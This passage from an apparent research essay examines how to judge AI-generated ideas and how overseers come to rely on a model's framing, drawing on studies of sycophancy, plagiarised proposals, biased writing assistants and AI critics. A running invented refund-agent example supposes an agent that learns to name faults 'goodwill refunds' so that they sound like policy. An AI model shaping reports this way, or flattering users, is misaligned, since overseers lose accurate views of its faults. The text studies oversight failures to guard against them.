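The ordinary model also raised participants' confidence about as much as the models told to be sycophantic. More people dropped out of the random-number group than out of any other. Even if every dropout is counted as a failure, about 25 percent of that group found the rule, roughly four times the rate with the ordinary model.

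Telling a model to stop complimenting its users would therefore not solve the problem. If someone asks for examples of a pattern they believe they have found, the model may give accurate examples selected to match that belief, without complimenting the user. Researchers can detect this only if they know the right answer or can find judges who do.

### What expert judges get wrong

Experts disagree a good deal. In *InsightPro* (2026), three of them scored 72 research ideas, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was 0.57. By a standard formula, the average score from three such experts would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the average from another three. A panel is therefore much more reliable than a single judge, though it does not correct mistakes that all its members share.

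Hiding the source is also hard. Reviewers for *IdeaTaste* (2026) did not know whether each document was an AI proposal or a paper from 2026, but when they reviewed AI proposals, they labelled them as AI-made about 86 percent of the time. A reviewer who dislikes or admires AI could then score the source instead of the idea. An editor could rewrite all the suggestions in one style, and the judges could record their guesses about the source so that researchers can check whether those guesses affected the scores.

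An AI judge costs less than the experts and can match their taste, but its ratings may still be wrong. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. *HindSight* (2026) had models generate 200 ideas from papers published before a certain date, then looked for similar ideas in later papers. The ideas that an AI judge rated more novel were less likely to have a match, with a correlation of −0.29. *IdeaScientist* (2026) adds that AI judges can reward style and favour their own writing.

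### Ideas that lose ground when people carry them out

The best evidence on how well experts judge ideas on paper comes from two linked trials. In the first, more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, took part in a blind comparison of experts' ideas with an AI system's. Reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran the second trial, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruiting 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it from either an expert or the AI system. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the main method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

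| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but those final differences are not statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The trial shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better. An idea's score on paper was mostly a weak predictor of its later score, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the others.

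The way the system selected ideas may explain some of the drop. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A tournament between written proposals favours ideas that read well. The human experts presumably drew more on their experience of what fails in practice.

The results call for some caution because participants spent about 113 hours on the human ideas and 94 on the AI ideas, and 23 of the 66 people who started did not finish. But reviewers found that both groups had written equally good code and followed the original ideas equally closely. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, so current models may well propose ideas that hold up better. The finding about human reviewers is probably less dated, because it concerns how much they can tell from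 a proposal.

Such trials are becoming cheaper in fields where a computer can run the experiment. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes later work by Si and others in which software carries out ideas for training language models. Using the results to guide the search for ideas outperformed the baselines, but training a model on them could make its ideas much less diverse. The approach also does not help with ideas that a computer cannot test, such as those about a patient's liver or a person's friendships.

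### Borrowed ideas in new words

The AI ideas' average novelty score fell by about a point after the ideas were carried out, even though carrying out an idea cannot make it less new. The reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily once they had a full paper to read. Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to look for copying and found a more direct sign that the original reviewers had missed some copying.

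The software from Si's first trial generated 36 of the 50 documents. The other 14 were examples that developers had published to show what their systems could do, including four from that trial. Experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers.

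Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5. They confirmed a 5 for 14 percent of the documents and a 4 for 10 percent, for a total of 24 percent. Including cases where they could not reach those authors, the total is 36 percent. Experts who expect to find plagiarism can also exaggerate it, and in four cases those authors lowered the score by at least two points.

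Two of the four examples from Si's first trial received a confirmed score of 4 or 5. One of them proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had described the same method and called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. Like Brooks's "chronoarithmics", the invented name made the idea look new, but unlike Brooks's idea, this one was sound and someone else had already published it.

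Gupta and Pruthi also had a model write deliberately plagiarised proposals and tested whether automatic checks could detect them. Given a proposal and its source side by side, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised about 89 percent of the copies. When the models had to find the source with an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught only 51 percent and GPT-4o 69 percent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 it checked. Finding the source is evidently much harder than recognising a copy when given both texts, because the copy no longer uses the source's vocabulary.

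In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts rated proposals from five newer systems, and the two best averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. The paper concludes that multi-stage systems can reduce plagiarism, but it did not check for copying. The breakdown by field also implies that most fields had only one expert, so the scores rest on very few opinions. The plagiarised proposals in Si's first trial had also received high novelty ratings, so such ratings cannot show that the problem has gone away.

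Borrowing a concept does not reduce its informational uplift, but the borrowing matters to a user who intends to publish. Researchers should therefore record separately whether a concept was new to the user and whether it was new to everyone.

### Ideas ahead of expert opinion

Judges can also reject something true because it contradicts what their field believes. Before May 2026, a panel of experts might well have marked down a suggestion to look in number fields for counterexamples to the unit distance conjecture, since most mathematicians believed the conjecture.

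Comparing ideas with later papers, as *HindSight* does, has a similar bias. It rewards ideas that other researchers soon had too, and gives no credit for a correct idea that nobody pursued. This may partly explain the negative correlation with novelty, because unusual ideas are less likely to match a later paper even if they are good.

Judges could have a third option, "cannot tell yet", for suggestions that are coherent but unproven. Researchers would report these separately and have them judged again after a few years. In the invented example, suppose the judges had marked 10 of the 40 rejected concepts "cannot tell yet". If all 10 later proved right and nothing changed in the search group, the uplift would rise from 15 to 20 points.

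### What the swap control catches

For a fair swap, the other suggestion has to have been written for someone with a broadly similar problem. A person who asked about a quarrel with a sister can easily tell that advice about a leaking roof was meant for someone else. An editor should also remove names and other details that the user supplied.

Suppose people rate the suggestions made for them 5.8 out of 7 on average and the swapped ones 5.3. The specificity is the difference, 0.5, so most of the high rating doesn't depend on the person's own problem. If the swapped ones average 2.9 instead, the specificity is 2.9, and the Barnum effect is unlikely to be the main explanation.

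Ratings that are compared with each other should come from the same session. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the models had information about the user from a survey or earlier conversations, and others had none. Changes in how useful and competent people found the model depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information. Someone comparing ratings from different days could therefore mistake familiarity with the model for a better fit.

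A highly specific suggestion can still be false. ChatGPT built Brooks's theory around his own remarks, and he would surely have rated it far above a theory written for somebody else. Suggestions with low specificity can be useful, because some people may never have thought of them. Advice to write down both sides of a disagreement, for example, would suit almost everyone who has quarrelled.

The swap control can miss sycophancy, so researchers also need to change the user's opinion while keeping the problem the same. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) does this with 30 decisions, each described once by someone leaning one way and once by someone leaning the other. It counts a model as sycophantic if the model raises more considerations for the user's leaning than against it.

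Naveed and Fain used a similar test, with 1,591 personal conflicts described from both sides. The ordinary version of the model gave answers that cleared both parties of blame in about 25 percent of the conflicts. In some of these, nobody may have been to blame. Still, a user who sees only one answer cannot tell whether the model would have given the other person the same one.

### Choosing what to compare the model with

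A comparison group matters most when people can do well without the model. In the medical trial, the control group named relevant conditions more often than the model users did, so the uplift was negative. Without the control group, the model users' results might have looked like a modest success.

Both groups need the same amount of time and the same reward for a good answer. Researchers also have to decide what counts as searching, since many search engines now show an answer written by a language model above the results. If the search group reads those answers, the study compares two ways of using AI. A comparison with a human adviser is harder to arrange but often fairer, especially for people at a university or law firm who could ask a colleague.

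The comparison can also understate a model's value, because everyone in the study has to look for an answer. Outside a study, many people would never book an appointment with a librarian or spend an evening searching, just as nobody had assembled the right experts for the unit distance problem. Adding a third group, whose members do whatever they normally do about such a problem, would show how much of the benefit comes from the model being easy to ask.

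### Testing again later

Someone who can repeat a term just after reading it has not necessarily learned to use it. In the later test, the person should decide whether the concept applies to a new case, without the model's help. The chess study tested grandmasters this way with new puzzles, although they solved them soon after studying the concepts. Some of the new cases should resemble the concept without being examples of it, because someone who hasn't understood the concept may apply it too broadly.

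Suppose that a month later, 30 of the 50 successful model users in the invented example can still use their concept, compared with 15 of the 20 successful search users. The uplift falls from 15 points to 7.5. This is plausible if people remember concepts better when they had to work to find them, but real results could as easily go the other way.

A month is also too short to show some benefits. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis had to wait for a clinical trial, and a term that someone learns today may only become useful ten years later, on a different problem. Waiting longer introduces other errors, because people drop out, forget where they learned a concept, or pick it up elsewhere. Researchers could test everyone after a month and a random subset again after a year or two. If the gap between the groups has grown by then, the one-month figure was too low.

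## Overseers who rely on a model's framing

The tests described so far need judges who can tell whether a suggestion is right. An overseer often has to assess an AI system's work without such judges. The work may run to thousands of pages or use methods the overseer does not know. The overseer therefore asks a model to summarise, categorise or explain it, and then thinks about the work in the model's terms.

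### How a label changes the next question

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent approved 10,000 last month, and Dana, who oversees it, asks a model to report any problems. The model finds 12 refunds that the shop's accounting software flagged as wrong. It describes them as an edge case involving orders paid in two currencies.

The description is true, since all 12 customers had paid in two currencies. But all 12 had also told the agent that a staff member had promised them a refund, and the agent had believed them without checking. The software flags a refund only when the amount does not match the payment, which rarely happens with a single currency. The agent may therefore have approved many other refunds based on invented promises without anyone noticing.

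| | If the report calls it an "edge case" | If the report calls it a "pattern" of believing unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's next question | How should the agent convert currencies? | How often does the agent believe such claims? |
| Where she looks | Other orders in two currencies | Approved refunds of every kind |
| What she changes | The currency rule | The agent must confirm promises with staff |

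Dana can check the currency explanation by opening the 12 records. It will pass, and she may then trust the report more. She can't check the unconfirmed promises this way, because the report does not mention them. To find them, she would have to go back to the records without knowing what she was looking for.

This can happen even when the model isn't deceptive, because every summary leaves something out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that a summary containing only true statements can still reverse its source's meaning by omission. It cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47 percent of cases contained invented material and 3.45 percent contained omissions. A reader can sometimes spot invented material from the summary alone but needs the original to find an omission.

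### Writing assistants with built-in opinions

Experiments on writing assistants offer the closest evidence on whether a model's framing influences people, although the participants were writing short essays, not overseeing a model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences.

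People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Ten percent of those whose opinion it supported said so, compared with 30 percent of those whose opinion it opposed. Taking more time seems to have reduced the assistant's influence only partly. Its effect on what people wrote was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes, though about half as large as among the fastest writers.

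In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by analysing 1,291 of the same writing sessions and interviewing 19 other people while replaying what each had just written. Writers had stopped asking "What do I think about this?" and started asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", which made the claim more cautious but kept the assistant's point. Some who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a rebuttal, so they still wrote about the assistant's topic.

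Dana is in a similar position when she asks herself whether "edge case" is accurate. The term is accurate, and by agreeing that it is, she has also accepted the topic.

Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of mentioning it. If 10 percent of people would otherwise have mentioned a topic, that is equivalent to about 31 percent mentioning it. Some of this association may reflect the writers' influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continued what they had already typed. The random assignment gives cleaner evidence of the assistant's influence. People with the favourable assistant wrote about different topics from those with the critical one, and both groups covered a narrower range than people who wrote alone.

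These sessions used a version of GPT-3, but newer experiments have found much the same. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants. In the first, an assistant favoured standardised testing in schools. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the assistant's users ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of its suggested words.

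Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, which had a smaller effect. An overseer who reads a finished report may therefore be less susceptible than one who writes an evaluation with the model's help. About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

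### When warnings help

For the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance. Before the writing task, they warned some participants that the assistant was biased, and they told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

Warnings have worked better elsewhere. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people a simulated medical task with AI recommendations and a message that either stressed the risk of error or gave the same information as an accuracy rate. People who saw the risk message followed fewer incorrect recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias. The warning may have worked because each recommendation had a right answer that people could look for on their own. A writer who is warned that an essay assistant is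 biased can't learn from the warning which topics the assistant has left out.

Warnings can also make people reject good information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for a consensus among economists that the participants did not share. The model persuaded people less when they believed it was politically biased, which would be unfortunate wherever the consensus was right. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's influence can be beneficial. A chatbot with accurate information moved people's ratings of political claims 0.35 of a point towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only other participants' answers.

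### Critiques that lead people to missed flaws

Models can also show overseers things they would have overlooked. A model's critique usually points to something specific that the overseer can check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that such critiques helped people find flaws even in answers the same model had written. This can work partly because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

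McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, to look for mistakes in code. People who used it wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. CriticGPT also found errors in training data that people had previously rated flawless, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts. But it reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, with teams of a person and the model falling in between. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so developers had to decide how many false alarms to accept.

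Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI made this choice for a later tool that reviews its programmers' code. They estimate the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an even chance of preventing an hour's work is worth 20 minutes (30 − 5 − 5). A comment about style that is 90 percent likely to be right but saves only 2 minutes is worth about −4 minutes (1.8 − 5 − 1), so the tool should leave it out.

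OpenAI accepted that its code review tool would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Programmers change their code after 52.7 percent of the tool's comments, which suggests that many are useful, but that figure doesn't measure what the tool left out. When the tool makes no comment, the code may be sound, or the tool may have detected a possible problem that fell below its threshold for commenting. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. The same model also writes much of the code, so the tool could miss errors that the model makes when writing.

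The newest results come mostly from reviews of scientific papers, and they are impressive:

- *PRISM* (2026) pooled the critical flaws found in a set of papers. One AI reviewer had found 64 percent of them, compared with 31 percent for human reviews. At least 3.6 percent of the flaws it raised were invented, and for another AI reviewer the figure was at least 16.2 percent.
- In a study described in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and the top-rated human review 48.2 percent.
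- *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on clean copies of papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of their objections were clearly false.

The last average combines objections with very different error rates. Among the leading systems, 30 percent of objections to the mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67 percent of those in machine learning papers were false, compared with 3 percent of general objections. Overseers who cannot follow the mathematics would most want help with it, but would also be least able to recognize false objections.

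A good list of criticisms also doesn't guarantee a good overall judgement. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes another experiment, in which some edits to papers broke a link between the evidence and a conclusion, while others were only superficial. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing cases that courts decide without hearing from the defendant. In a study with 204 participants, those with the assistant generally reviewed the cases more accurately and efficiently. They relied on it too much at times but still caught most of its mistakes. The assistant had to address seven fixed requirements, so it did not determine what the reviewers would consider. Dana could likewise give the model her own list of questions, though the list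 would only cover problems she had already thought of.

### New words for a model's concepts

Sometimes an overseer's vocabulary limits what they can understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, as AlphaZero's chess ideas suggest, and that people need new words for the machines' concepts.

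One of Hewitt and colleagues' reasons is that a familiar word can hide a difference between a model's concept and the human one. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

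They also consider the objection that a long enough description in existing words would suffice. They answer that without the word "house", language would be cumbersome and people could not form words such as "houseboat". This shows that new words are useful, but a long description can still be accurate, so the "can't" in their title is too strong.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of making such words:

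1. Add an invented word to a model's vocabulary and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
2. Collect requests that end with "Give me a ___ answer", using the new word, and pair them with examples of some behaviour, such as replying in one sentence.
3. Adjust only the numbers that represent the new word until it produces that behaviour.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Replace the word with the model's description and see whether the behaviour stays the same.

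The last step is called *plug-in evaluation*. In tests of seven behaviours on a small Google model, the new words produced an average of 92 percent of the intended change, and the model's longer descriptions produced 83 percent. The description of a word that made the model overuse "like" produced only 32 percent, and a reader might have accepted that description without the test.

A description can also pass the test and still mislead people. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, it offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and another Google model's median reply from 37 sentences to four. A person would probably take "a lack answer" to mean one with something missing rather than a short one.

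Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that models work out what a person already knows and choose explanations accordingly, as a good teacher does. They also argue that people should start this work now, while most models are still cooperative and know little that people don't.

### Letting the judged system define the terms

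The obvious objection is that the system being judged would help define the terms of the judgement. Suppose the refund agent writes its own report and teaches Dana the term "goodwill refund", meaning a refund based on a promise that nobody confirmed. The term describes a real group of cases that she may not have had a word for, but it makes a fault sound like a policy. She might then ask how many goodwill refunds the shop can afford, when she should be asking why the agent grants refunds without confirming the promises.

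The agent could do this unintentionally. If its developers trained it on overseers' ratings of its reports, and overseers preferred reports that made problems sound manageable, it could learn to use such terms, which would be a form of sycophancy even without any praise.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss important behaviour and is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive people. As a remedy, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while altering its internal workings and compare its explanations with what changes. They liken this to neurosurgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery. They do not report testing it.

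The objection is weaker for the invented words, because the researchers choose the behaviour, supply the examples and test the description. In an open conversation, the model also chooses which concepts to teach. An overseer can reasonably learn a term from the system under review, but someone other than that system should choose the categories for judging it.

### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | In Dana's case | Main cost |
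|---|---|---|
| Look at raw material | She reads some refund records herself | Rare problems require large samples |
| Write one's own description first | She notes what the flagged refunds have in common before opening the report | It uses time the report was supposed to save |
| Ask an independently trained model | It describes the refunds without seeing the first report | Someone has to settle disagreements |
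| Require a prediction that could fail | If currencies are the problem, refunds on other orders should be sound | Someone has to design and run the test |

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of showing people raw material. People checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model, with help from a fact-checking AI system. Ten groups saw different amounts of the fact-checking system's output or none. The main results are for 280 sentences on which that system had low confidence.

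Showing people the system's search results and quotations from its sources, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71.3 percent without help to 79.3 percent when the system's verdict was right, and made no significant difference when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the system was right, but when the system was wrong, people were significantly less accurate than with no help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that if an assistant "spoon-feeds" people a persuasive answer, they may always defer to it, in which case their involvement adds nothing.

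In a later round, when the participants had more practice and were better at checking facts, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. The system chose the quotations, so the experiment did not test what people would find in material they selected themselves.

Dana can avoid that dependence by checking a random sample of refunds. If 5 percent of all refunds are wrong, a sample of 60 will include at least one wrong refund about 95 percent of the time. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 6 percent. She also has to recognise the error, which may mean contacting staff about each promise.

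Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, writes down his own thoughts before he uses AI, so that he knows the initial idea is his. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw an AI system's advice reduced their reliance on it. But people who decide first can still be swayed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33 percent of the time. These were choices between two options, and a written description may be harder to abandon. Dana would at least have a record of what she thought before she read the report.

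Evidence on using a second model to check the first is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by the Claude model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

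Song counted errors and did not compare rival descriptions. Jain and colleagues came closer to such a comparison when they showed one group the AI system's arguments both for and against a sentence's accuracy. The paired arguments neither misled nor helped people, perhaps because people ignored both. Rival framings may work better if they lead the overseer to look at different things.

Requiring a prediction seems to be untested with human overseers, although plug-in evaluation automates the same idea. Its usefulness depends on which prediction the overseer chooses. A model that attributes the errors to currencies might predict that more orders in two currencies will go wrong next month. That would probably come true even if the real fault were that the agent believes unconfirmed promises, so Dana could not use it to tell which explanation was right. She needs a case where the two explanations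 predict different results, such as an order in one currency from a customer who falsely claims that staff promised a refund. She could send the agent 20 test requests of this kind in an afternoon.
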